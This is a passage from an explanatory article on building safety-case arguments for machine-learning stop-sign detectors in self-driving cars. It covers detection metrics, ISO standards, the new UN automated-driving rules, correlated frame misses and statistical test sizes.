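# Assurance arguments for machine-learning perception components in automotive safety cases

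## What has to be argued, and to whom

An assurance argument for a perception component is a chain of claims, reasoning and evidence about the part of a vehicle's software that turns sensor data into a list of objects on and around the road. It belongs to the safety case, a larger argument in which a manufacturer sets out why the whole vehicle is acceptably safe in a stated context. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore platforms have written safety cases for decades. Machine learning adds a new difficulty because much perception software now consists of a neural network that developers train on labelled images, and nobody writes down the rule by which it tells a stop sign from a red awning. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, point out that engineers cannot settle whether such a model meets its safety requirements by inspecting it or by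 applying formal methods. Developers therefore usually set a numerical target for the component and measure its performance. Someone then has to argue that the target is strict enough and that the component meets it, and someone else has to judge the argument.

The example here is a perception component that detects stop signs for a car that drives itself on town streets while nobody inside watches the road. The component must find stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of camera frames. The car, its test results and all figures about it are invented. Engineers derive a figure such as 95% from a requirement on the vehicle in a separate calculation.

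### One image, from camera to brakes

The camera records a frame in which a stop sign 80 metres ahead appears as a reddish patch of about 20 by 20 pixels. Ordinary code corrects the lens distortion and scales the image to the size that the network accepts. The network returns a few hundred candidate boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score can be read as a probability only if the developers have calibrated it, so that about six in ten boxes with a score of 0.6 are right. Ordinary code then deletes every box that scores below a fixed value, the confidence threshold, and merges boxes that overlap heavily, because networks often return several boxes for the same sign. The perception component outputs one line of data, which contains the label "stop sign", four box coordinates and the score 0.62.

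The encompassing system does the rest. Tracking software matches the box with boxes from neighbouring frames and passes a sign on only after several detections agree. Fusion software compares the sign with a map or data from a second sensor and estimates its distance. A planner works out where the car should stop, and a controller applies the brakes. A single missed frame therefore seldom changes what the car does, but if the component misses a sign in frame after frame, the car can enter the junction without slowing down.

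### Counting hits and misses

To score the component, testers compare its boxes with boxes that people have drawn around the signs by hand. A detection that matches a real sign is a true positive. A detection with no sign behind it is a false positive, and a sign without a detection is a false negative. Two ratios follow:

- recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives), the share of real signs that the component finds;
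- precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives), the share of its detections that are real.

Testers do not report plain accuracy because any image has countless places with no sign where the component correctly finds none.

Whether a box "matches" also depends on the intersection over union (IoU) that the tester requires. IoU is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, so it is 0 for boxes that do not overlap and 1 for identical ones. Testers often accept a match from 0.5 upwards, but the threshold varies, and a recall figure means little without it. Suppose the predicted box for the sign at 80 metres has the right size but sits 5 pixels too far to the left. The shared strip is 15 pixels wide and the combined width is 25, which gives an IoU of 0.6. At 20 metres the same sign fills 80 by 80 pixels, and the same error gives 75/85, or 0.88. A tester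 who requires an IoU of 0.7 would count the distant sign as missed and its box as a false positive, though the error would hardly affect the planner.

The confidence threshold matters even more. The table shows results for one trained network on 1,000 invented test frames, each with exactly one stop sign within 80 metres.

| Confidence threshold | True positives | False negatives | False positives | Recall | Precision |
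|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 970 | 30 | 120 | 97.0% | 89.0% |
| 0.5 | 950 | 50 | 40 | 95.0% | 96.0% |
| 0.7 | 900 | 100 | 10 | 90.0% | 98.9% |

The same network just meets its recall target with a threshold of 0.5 and fails it with 0.7. Lowering the threshold raises recall but also produces more phantom signs, and a car that brakes hard for a phantom sign may be hit from behind. The recall target also needs a limit on false positives, because otherwise a detector that reports stop signs everywhere would meet it.

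The table also doesn't show how the misses are distributed. The 50 false negatives in the middle row could be 50 different signs, each missed once as the car approached, or a single sign missed 50 times in a row. Per-frame recall is 95% either way, but the tracking software can compensate only for the first pattern.

Research papers on object detection mostly report a different figure, mean average precision. For each class of object, testers sweep the threshold from high to low, plot precision against recall and take the area under the curve, which is the average precision. Mean average precision is the mean of these values over all classes, and in some benchmarks over several IoU levels too. The draft European standard *oSIST prEN 18281:2026* (2026) lists average precision among its metrics. Mean average precision is useful for comparing networks but poorly suited to stating a safety requirement,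 because the car runs at one threshold and the figure includes results at thresholds the car never uses. A high mean can also hide a weak result for a single class, such as stop signs.

### Drawing the argument

Even if the test report shows 95%, the claim that the component is good enough depends on where the test frames came from, which conditions they cover and how the rest of the car handles a missed detection. Safety engineers often draw these dependencies in Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. A claim is called a "goal" and goes in a rectangle. A "strategy", in a parallelogram, states how the author breaks a goal into smaller ones. Evidence is called a "solution" and goes in a circle. An oval marked with an A holds an assumption, which the author takes as true without arguing for it. Arrows with solid heads run from each claim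 down to its support, and arrows with hollow heads run sideways to assumptions and context.

A fragment for the stop-sign detector could have these five nodes. Its first goal refers to the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions that engineers design the system for.

| Node | Text | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | Within the ODD, the component finds stop signs within 80 metres in at least 95% of frames | top of the fragment |
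| Strategy | Argue separately for day, dusk and night | supports Goal 1 |
| Assumption | The test frames resemble the frames that the car will meet in service | attached to the strategy |
| Goal 2 | At night, recall is at least 95% | supports the strategy |
| Solution | Night test report: signs found in 2,910 of 3,000 frames | supports Goal 2 |

A full diagram would add goals for day and dusk, and above Goal 1 it would continue up to a claim about the vehicle. Using the notation doesn't make an argument sound. If all 3,000 night frames come from streets with lamps and the ODD includes roads without them, the test report is still accurate but no longer supports Goal 1. The weak point is the assumption in the oval at the side, which a reviewer who checks only the circles will miss. But the diagram does put that assumption on the page, where a second person can challenge it.

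### Faults, insufficiencies and attacks

A car can miss a stop sign for quite different reasons, and the automotive industry has divided them among separate standards.

A bit in the memory of the car's computer may flip, corrupting one of the network's parameters and causing the component to return empty lists. ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety, covers faults of this kind, both random hardware failures and systematic mistakes such as software bugs. Under the standard, engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how well people could still avert the harm. Together, the three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, or show that ordinary quality management is enough. The level sets how rigorous development and verification must be, with D the strictest, but it does not specify what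 recall a trained model must achieve.

A perception component can also perform too poorly when nothing has broken. For example, when the evening sun is low behind a stop sign, the camera may show only a dark octagon without red or lettering, and the network may not detect the sign even though it works as its developers built it. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency and the low sun a triggering condition. ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers such cases. As Skoglund and colleagues explain, it also covers insufficiencies in the specification. If the developers never considered stop signs held up by road workers, the component could meet its specification in full and the car would still fail to stop for one.

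The third possibility is that someone glues a printed patch to the sign, with a pattern computed to make the network miss it. Deliberate manipulation falls under ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. Testers can estimate the share of frames with low sun, but an attacker looks for the frames on which the component fails. A recall of 95% on ordinary traffic therefore does not support any conclusion about a sign that someone has tampered with.

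ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 did not start from machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, fills part of the gap. First published in December 2024, it is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue sooner than a full international standard. Its introduction describes it as a framework that tailors or extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 for their functional insufficiencies. ISO 21448 concerns functions that depend on awareness of the surroundings, so an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its own performance falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448. The introduction also lists related publications on AI safety but leaves out ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard, so a team that wants to cover an attack such as an adversarial patch on a road sign must add the security work itself.

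ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify what recall a stop-sign detector needs. It states that applications of AI in vehicles differ too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Instead, it gives principles for an assurance argument that each project builds for itself, with a clause on how to structure and evaluate the argument and an annex with an example. Hazard analysis is outside its scope because it is done at vehicle level, so the perception team receives the severity of a missed stop sign from others. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies the framework to an object-detection function.

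The old and new documents each cover part of the component. According to Skoglund and colleagues, the trained model comes under ISO/PAS 8800, while pre- and post-processing code that involves no AI stays under ISO 26262, even inside an AI system. The confidence threshold in the stop-sign detector is a constant in ordinary post-processing code, so by this division it falls under ISO 26262, but changing it raises recall from 90% to 97% in the table above. Two teams that each verify their own part could easily leave the threshold to one another.

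Skoglund and colleagues also stress that system and component requirements affect each other. If the network cannot reach 95% at night, or the team cannot collect enough night frames to show that it does, the team takes the problem back to the designers of the encompassing system. The designers can restrict the car to daylight, or add a different kind of sensor or a redundant channel, and then set the component a target it can meet.

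All four ISO documents are voluntary. A carmaker's contract may require a supplier to follow them, and an assessor may check for compliance, but ignoring one is not in itself illegal. UN Regulation No. 155 does set legal requirements for cybersecurity. Governments impose the duty to present a safety case.

### Who demands the argument

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in Geneva where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. It adopted two largely parallel texts because two treaties with different members govern its work. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the European Union, Japan and South Korea. These members use type approval, in which an authority must approve a vehicle type before it can be sold, and they recognise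 one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members also include the United States, China and Canada. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, while the global technical regulation is a template that each country can choose whether to turn into domestic law.

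Both texts apply to systems that perform the entire driving task within a defined ODD, from Level 3 upwards on the usual scale of driving automation. At Level 3, a person may look away but must take over on request. Neither text covers driver assistance, where a human watches the road throughout. Both therefore apply to the self-driving town car in the example, but not to a car that uses the identical detector only to warn its driver of stop signs.

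Most of what the manufacturer must deliver is argument. Japan's representative, who co-chairs the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Auditors examine the safety management system, which is the set of processes a company uses to manage safety from development to the end of operation. The safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a type-approval authority reviews the safety case under the UN Regulation. Under the global technical regulation, a designated assessor may review it, depending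 on the country.

For the stop-sign detector, the relevant duty is qualitative. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, quotes the rule that the system "shall detect and respond to objects and events relevant to" its driving, and notes that the text sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but nobody has fixed how to apply that benchmark. One proposal for the accompanying guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, would have manufacturers explain how they determine and use the benchmark, and would not presume any approach to be better than the others. The 95% is therefore the manufacturer's own figure, which it has to defend.

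Lawmakers had reasons to choose this route, since a fixed test can become outdated and developers can tune a system to pass it. But the reviewer must now judge an argument instead of relying on a pass or fail result from a test track, and two authorities may judge the same argument differently even though each must recognise the other's approvals. The text also leaves some of this open. In a paper of September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the United Kingdom pointed to requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching provision for assessment, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement.

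As of early December 2026, Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The formal notification by the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, and the regulation will be adopted and enter into force six months later, around 30 January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object before then. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules would take effect in roughly a month, which does not fit this procedure. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* gives the number of parties as 62, so thirteen would have to object to stop the regulation. That is improbable, because more than half of the parties took part in the June vote and all of those agreed. The official guidance will arrive later. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the forum may adopt it in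 March 2027, so the first authorities to receive a safety case under the new regulation may have to work from a draft.

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 was adopted by vote in June, but it binds manufacturers only where a country has written it into its own law. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, which a safety case is not. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not write the regulation into law. The American road-safety regulator is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on the safety case. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China's industry ministry is drafting mandatory national standards that build on the global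 text and add more detailed technical requirements for Levels 3 and 4. The European Union would have less to change, because its existing type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, already require manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks and to have a safety management system.

Sandhu and colleagues note that the new rules also place duties on software developers further down the supply chain, so the firm that trains the stop-sign network will have to provide evidence for another company's safety case. They add that the rules assume the software does not keep learning in the vehicle in a way that changes how it drives. This helps the firm considerably, because its test results then apply to the same model that runs on the road, at least until the next update.

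Some developers are replacing the separate perception component with an end-to-end system, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task, from camera image to driving decision. Such a system may not produce a list of detected signs, and without one, engineers cannot measure recall or base a safety argument on a recall target. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the drafting group work out which requirements these systems need, citing their limited transparency and the difficulty of tracing the cause of an accident.

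## Turning a vehicle safety requirement into a recall target

Engineers should derive a recall target from a limit on harm to people. For stop signs, they first decide how often the car may injure someone because it drove past a sign, then calculate how many signs it may miss, and from that how often the perception component may miss a sign in a single frame. The standards give little help with the later steps. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system. It notes that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already broken the limit for the vehicle down into error rates for the AI component. ISO 21448 recommends this breakdown but is vague about how to do it.

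### How much harm is tolerable

ISO 21448 requires an acceptance criterion, which defines when the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers derive this criterion from a benchmark, such as the rate at which human drivers crash. They then translate the criterion into a validation target, a value that determines whether a test passes or fails.

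The standard lists several principles for choosing the benchmark. A positive risk balance requires the car to cause less harm overall than human driving. The French principle "globalement au moins aussi bon" requires it to be at least as good overall as similar systems already in use. Minimum endogenous mortality allows a new technology to add only slightly to the risk of death that people already face. "As low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, requires every risk reduction that is worth its cost.

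According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426 both use human driving performance as the baseline, but only the EU text ties that baseline to the system's own operational design domain (ODD). That difference matters a lot for a town car, because national crash rates include many miles of motorway, where there are no stop signs.

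The human benchmark is also hard to establish. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) describes this problem for driverless trains. Assuming that a train driver makes one error in 1,000 hours leads to a demanding target for the perception system. But recent studies found that even in good visibility drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, which would justify a much less demanding target. The research project safe.trAIn chose a 1% probability of failure each time the system is needed.

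Engineers have to convert the limit on harm into a limit on misses. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) gives the usual formula: for each scenario, multiply its frequency by the probability of a crash and the severity of the consequences, then add up the results over the whole ODD. Suppose the manufacturer of the stop-sign car accepts one injury crash from missed signs per 10 million miles, and one missed sign in 10,000 leads to such a crash. The car may then miss one sign per 1,000 miles. Both inputs are invented, and the second would be hard to establish for a real car because it depends on the traffic on the crossing road and on whether other drivers brake in time. If one miss in 1,000 led to an injury crash, the car could miss only one sign per 10,000 miles, and every requirement derived from that figure would be ten times stricter.

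### Three requirements for the component

The requirement in the running example, finding a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, comes from *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), which BSI, the British standards body, published in January 2025. Hawkins starts with a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and divides it by the number of signs the car will meet over that distance to get the permitted probability of missing any one of them. The system architect then specifies in how many frames the component must find a sign for the car to respond safely, and the car's braking determines how far away the sign may be.

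Hawkins gives neither the permitted number of misses nor the arithmetic, so the figures here are illustrative. If the car may miss one sign per 1,000 miles and meets 200 signs in that distance, it may miss 0.5% of them. At 50 km/h, braking gently at 2.5 m/s², the car needs about 39 metres to stop. If a sign comes into range at 80 metres, the component has 41 metres, or about three seconds, to detect it. At ten frames a second, that gives it 30 usable frames. Raising the permitted speed to 60 km/h increases the stopping distance to 56 metres and halves the number of usable frames to 15.

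Hawkins arrives at three requirements:

- the component correctly detects stop signs on the car's planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of frames where a sign exists within 80 metres;
- where no stop sign exists on the planned path, it reports one in no more than 1% of frames;
- it places signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The 1% is an interpretation. The original wording is that the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame", which makes sense only as a limit on false detections. The limit is loose, because the camera delivers about 1.16 million frames over 1,000 miles at 50 km/h, and the component could falsely report a stop sign in some 11,500 of them and still comply. The rest of the vehicle has to filter out nearly all of these false detections before they trigger braking.

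The position requirement exists because a sign may apply to a different road. If the component places a sign for the motorway exit over the main carriageway, the car may brake abruptly among fast traffic.

### Why 0.90 mean average precision is a weak translation

Hawkins then replaces the three requirements with a single one that developers can use in training: the mean average precision for stop signs must be at least 0.90. A companion requirement extends this to specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. Average precision is attractive because it reflects recall, precision and the placing of the boxes together. Hawkins cautions that anyone who uses such a composite has to understand how it combines the three parts. He also says that the threshold of 0.90 needs a justification, but it's difficult to see how one could be given.

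Suppose two hypothetical detectors are tested on 1,000 frames with one stop sign each. Detector A finds 900 of the signs with no false detections, but returns no box for the other 100 at any confidence threshold. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9, so the area under its precision-recall curve is 0.90. Detector B can find every sign, but one in ten of its detections is false at every threshold, so its area is also 0.90.

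| At the operating threshold | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Signs found | 900 | 970 |
| False detections | 0 | 108 |
| Recall | 90% | 97% |
| Precision | 100% | 90% |

Detector A meets the average precision requirement but cannot reach 95% recall at any setting. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example of three detectors with an average precision of 0.5, although one finds half the objects and another finds all of them. The paper also notes that average precision depends only on the order of the confidence scores. If a developer divided every score by ten, the average precision would stay the same, but a car with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would detect no signs.

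The translation of the 1.2 metres into IoU is no better. At 80 metres the sign in the example is 20 pixels wide, so if the real sign is 75 centimetres across, 1.2 metres corresponds to 32 pixels. A box 20 pixels too far to the left is only 75 centimetres off, but it doesn't overlap the sign at all, so its IoU is 0. Errors in depth can violate the requirement and still score well on IoU. If the software estimates distance from the size of the box, a box 21 pixels wide instead of 20 puts the sign at 76 metres, nearly 4 metres too close, but its IoU is 0.91, which any tester would accept. Hawkins proposes to validate the translation by showing that boxes which fail on IoU also violate the distance requirement. The safety argument needs the converse, that boxes which violate the distance requirement always fail on IoU, and the 21-pixel box is a counterexample.

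The requirement also doesn't state an IoU threshold. A team could avoid these problems by keeping the original requirements and testing each one directly at the confidence threshold the car will use.

### From frames to signs

Whether 95% recall keeps the car within its budget of 0.5% missed signs depends on whether the errors in neighbouring frames are related.

If errors in different frames are independent, the probability of missing a sign in all 30 usable frames is 0.05³⁰, or about 10⁻³⁹. Even if the car needs ten detections before it reacts, the probability of getting fewer than ten is only around 10⁻²⁰, so it would practically never miss a sign. If the errors are fully dependent, the component detects a given sign in either every frame or none, so it misses 5% of signs, ten times the budget.

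Real detectors fall in between. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, call the independence assumption unrealistic for complex detectors that run many times a second, because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene and a network that fails on one will probably fail on the next. They model this with a Markov chain, in which an object switches between "detectable" and "not detectable" and its next state depends only on its current one. A simplified version for the stop sign needs just one extra number, the probability that a missed frame is followed by another. Recall per frame is 95% in every row of this table.

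| Probability that a miss follows a miss | Average run of misses | Signs missed in all 30 frames | Compared with the 0.5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 1 frame | practically none | met |
| 80% | 5 frames | 0.008% | met |
| 90% | 10 frames | 0.24% | half used |
| 95% | 20 frames | 1.1% | exceeded twofold |
| 100% (fully dependent) | whole approach | 5% | exceeded tenfold |

The budget runs out when about 92% of misses are followed by another miss, so the average run of misses lasts 1.3 seconds. Runs of this length are quite possible when the sun is low behind the sign or a branch hangs in front of it.

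Some signs may also be undetectable in every frame, for instance because they are faded or have an unusual design. If such signs are 0.5% of all signs, they alone use the whole budget, though they account for only one in ten missed frames.

Isolated misses do occur. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) studies cases in which a detector loses an object for one frame but detects it in the frames before and after. A tracker can bridge these gaps, but if it assumes that misses are independent, it can make long runs of misses worse. In an example from Motro and Ghosh, a tracker assigns a 99.9% probability to a car's existence, and the detector then misses the car in three consecutive frames. If the tracker treats each miss as an independent event with a probability of 5%, the probability it assigns to the car's existence drops to 11%.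 If it allows for persistent failures, that probability is still 87.5%.

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how missed detections affect driving. They connected the open-source driving software Apollo to a simulator, replaced its perception with a model that drops objects at random, and had the car follow another vehicle to a red light. Collisions became rarer as the share of detected frames rose to about 75%, but further increases made no difference. The length of the longest gap in detection mattered much more. This supports a limit on gaps for objects that stay in the car's path, as a stop sign does. A pedestrian crossing the road is a harder case. In another of their tests, the software detected the pedestrian in every frame but kept losing track of them, could not estimate their speed and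 failed to brake.

Engineers can set the limit on phantom signs in a similar way. In ISO 21448's example of an emergency braking system, as Betschinske and colleagues describe it, engineers divide the distance that all vehicles travel in a year by the number of rear-end collisions, and the system may brake without cause at most once in that distance. Suppose the result for town traffic is 500,000 miles. A component that reports phantoms in 1% of frames would produce nearly six million of them over that distance, and at most one may trigger the brakes. Requiring five detections in a row before braking would be enough if the phantoms were independent. However, Motro and Ghosh expect most false detections to come from stationary features of a place seen from a particular angle. A red advertising board, for example, would easily produce five in a row for every passing car.

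So the component needs a requirement for whole approaches as well as one for recall per frame. It may fail to deliver enough detections in time on at most 0.5% of approaches. The designers of the surrounding system have to define "enough" and "in time", because both depend on the tracker and the brakes.

### Linking the frame to the crash

The Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP) is a template for this reasoning. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues developed it at the University of Waterloo with the supplier DENSO and described it in *The missing link* (2021). They had found that published safety cases contained claims about crashes per million miles and about a detector's hit rate, but no argument showing how the hit rate affected the crash rate.

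ISCaP's top claim is an upper limit on the probability of a crash caused by the perception component. Engineers divide this limit among hazardous misperception patterns, each of which pairs a driving scenario with the sequences of perception errors that would make the car behave dangerously in it. For each pattern, they multiply three factors: how often the scenario occurs, how often the errors occur within it, and how often they then cause a crash. They also have to show that each pattern includes every dangerous sequence for its scenario, and they set aside part of the limit for hazards that no pattern covers.

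The middle factor concerns the perception component. ISCaP splits it by conditions that affect perception but not driving, such as crowded scenes or unusual paintwork. A "linking expression" then converts the single-frame error rate into the probability of a dangerous sequence. The calculation of 0.05 to the power of 30 was the simplest kind of linking expression.

Salay and colleagues worked through one pattern, a stopped car ahead, using a laser-based detector and a test car with a top speed of 40 km/h. Physical analysis and simulation showed that interrupting braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, could cause a collision in the worst case. The tracker dropped an object only after nine consecutive misses, so a collision required the detector to miss the stopped car in at least 14 frames out of a maximum of 55. The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 frames in ordinary scenes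 and in 4.5% of only 67 frames in crowded scenes. Adding a margin for sampling error raised these rates to 6.7% and 11%.

Assuming independent errors, the probability of 14 misses was about 1 in 87,000 for ordinary scenes and 1 in 490 for crowded ones. Crowded scenes were rare and the detector had done slightly better in them, but they contributed almost nine-tenths of the total risk because the test set had so few frames of them. The final bound was 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, which allows a crash about every 5,000 kilometres at 40 km/h and ten frames a second. If the measured rates were exact, the same formula would give one crash in roughly 850,000 kilometres. Most of the difference comes from uncertainty due to the small test set.

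The case study also shows that the recall target depends strongly on the tracker. With a tracker that dropped objects after three misses, eight missed frames would be enough, and the probability for ordinary scenes would rise from about 0.001% to 3%. A supplier told only "95% recall" cannot know which kind of tracker the detector will be used with.

Salay and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is the weak point. They write that it may hold for typical cars, but if the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably miss it in every later frame too, so unusual cars need their own linking expression. ISCaP makes the assumption an explicit part of the argument, so a reviewer can find it and ask for data, but it doesn't supply the missing correlation between frames.

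Redundant sensors can relax the target, but they add another independence assumption. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes for a pedestrian when at least two of its three sensors (a camera, a laser scanner and a radar) agree. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor never misses the pedestrian, another misses once and the third misses twice. If the sensors fail independently, the combined failure probability is about 1 in 90,000. Showing this by testing the complete system would take about 100 times as much data. For stop signs, a map could serve as the other channel, but it would help little with a temporary roadworks sign that is missing from the map and that the network has never seen.

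### Which objects count

Recall depends on which frames testers count in the denominator. If they count every frame within 80 metres of the sign, a car at a steady 50 km/h records almost half of them after it has passed the point where it should have begun to brake. Suppose the component finds the sign in 90% of the frames before that point and in all of the later ones, when the sign is large and easy to see. Its recall within 80 metres is then about 95%, and it appears to meet the requirement. Recordings in which the car slows down for the sign raise recall further, because the car spends longer close to it. A sounder requirement would count only frames from 80 metres down to the braking point.

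Occlusion raises the same problem. Suppose a parked van hides more than half of the sign in 40 of 1,000 frames, and the component misses the sign in 30 of those 40 and in 20 of the other 960. Recall is 95% over all frames, but 97.9% (940 of 960) if the occluded ones are left out. Excluding them can be reasonable, since no network can find a sign that the camera cannot see. But the car must still stop, so the encompassing system has to cover these cases, for instance by using a map or slowing down near parked vans.

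Hawkins also limits the requirement to signs on the planned path. This sensibly excludes signs that face a side street, but it means somebody has to label every sign in the test data as relevant or not.

Relevance is harder to define for vehicles and pedestrians, because a typical street scene contains dozens of them and most will never come near the car. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a scene in which a detector has a recall of 5/9 and perfect precision. One of the objects it missed is a cyclist on a collision course, so the paper's proposed metric gives the detector a score of zero. *EPSM* (2025) describes a simulated junction where the detector misses one vehicle, which is about to hit the car from the left. Yet the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 throughout.

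In *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022) give each object a weight between 0 and 1 based on its distance, how close it will pass if nobody changes speed or direction, and how soon. Missing a car that is about to collide therefore lowers their safety-weighted recall far more than missing one that is driving away. They compared nine detectors on a public dataset using 1,500 combinations of cut-off values for distance and time. When they accepted detections up to 4 metres from the object's true position, the ranking differed from the standard one in 1,425 of the combinations. With a limit of half a metre, it differed in 567. Relevance therefore matters to the choice of detector, but so do the cut-off values, and a developer who picks them after seeing the results could favour a particular detector.

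Mori, Storms and Peters (2023), in *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories*, treat an object as irrelevant only if, allowing for all uncertainties, it doesn't restrict the car's safe actions. This errs on the side of counting too many objects as relevant, which suits a safety argument better than using weights, but they have worked it out only for collisions on motorways.

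There is no agreed definition of relevance yet. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) lists several in current use, some based on whether missing an object could be dangerous and others on whether a human driver would react to it. Ceccarelli (2024), in *Object criticality for safer navigation*, acknowledges that there is little evidence so far that accounting for relevance makes driving safer. The paper does offer partial results in which it reduced the likelihood of dangerous trajectories. For an assurance argument, it seems best to report plain recall next to any relevance-weighted figure and to fix the definition of relevance before testing begins.

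### A fixed target or as low as practicable

Under a numerical target such as the permitted 0.5% of missed signs, a team whose component misses 0.3% may stop there. Under ALARP, if another month of collecting night images would reduce misses to 0.1% at modest cost, the team still has to do it or explain why the cost is out of proportion to the benefit.

Conversely, a component might still miss 1% of signs after its developers have tried everything they can afford, making it as safe as is practicable but not safe enough. ALARP therefore normally applies only below an upper limit on risk that must be met whatever the cost. When the two are used together, the numerical target sets the minimum the component must achieve, and ALARP determines how far beyond it the developers must go.

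A numerical target requires a test on fresh data with a stated level of statistical confidence, whereas ALARP requires a record of what the developers tried, what each measure achieved and why they stopped. For example, a reviewer could ask why the team hadn't lowered the detector's confidence threshold, which is easy to do and raises recall. The team would have to answer that the additional phantom braking would cause more harm than the additional detections would prevent. ALARP therefore has to be judged on the risk from the whole car, because judging by recall alone would always favour the lowest threshold.

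A numerical target also needs a stated scope. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) distinguishes "global" criteria, which apply to the system's whole operation, from "scenario-based" ones. If nine-tenths of the frames are from daylight and the component finds signs in 97% of those frames, it can drop to 77% at night and still average 95%. It would then meet a 95% global target while missing signs in nearly one in four night-time frames. Setting a target for each scenario would expose this, but testers would need many more frames because each scenario requires enough data of its own.

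## Testing whether the target is met

The number of frames each scenario needs depends on the claim the test has to support. Testers measure recall on a sample of signs, but the claim in the safety case covers every sign the car will meet in its operational design domain. A detector that finds 57 of 60 signs has a measured recall of 95%. Its true recall could still be only 90%, because a detector with 90% recall finds 57 or more of 60 signs in about 14% of tests.

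Testers state a confidence level with the result. "Recall is at least 95%, with 95% confidence" means that a detector with a lower recall would pass the same test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the claim has a 95% probability of being true, because that probability also depends on how good engineers could expect the detector to be before they tested it. They have to argue that from other evidence, such as how they developed the detector.

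### Passing without a miss

The simplest test allows no misses at all. If the true recall is r and the cases are independent, the detector finds all n signs with probability rⁿ. For 95% confidence this must be no more than 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(r).

For a recall of 95%, the result is 58.4, so the test needs 59 cases. For 99.9%, it needs 2,995. As a rule of thumb, n is about 3 divided by the permitted share of misses, so a target ten times stricter needs ten times as many cases.

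The 59-case test protects the public from poor detectors, but a manufacturer with a good detector can easily fail it. A detector with a true recall of 99% misses signs at a fifth of the permitted rate, yet it has only a 55% chance (0.99⁵⁹) of finding all 59 signs and passing. To pass nine times out of ten, it would need a recall of 99.8%.

A larger test can allow some misses. If the detector misses k of n signs, the exact binomial lower bound on recall is the value of r that solves

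Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) (1 − r)ⁱ rⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. The left side is the probability that a detector with recall r misses k signs or fewer. The table shows how many cases are needed to bring the lower bound up to 95%.

| Misses allowed | Independent cases needed | Chance that a detector with 99% recall fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 45% |
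| 1 | 93 | 24% |
| 2 | 124 | 13% |
| 3 | 153 | 7% |
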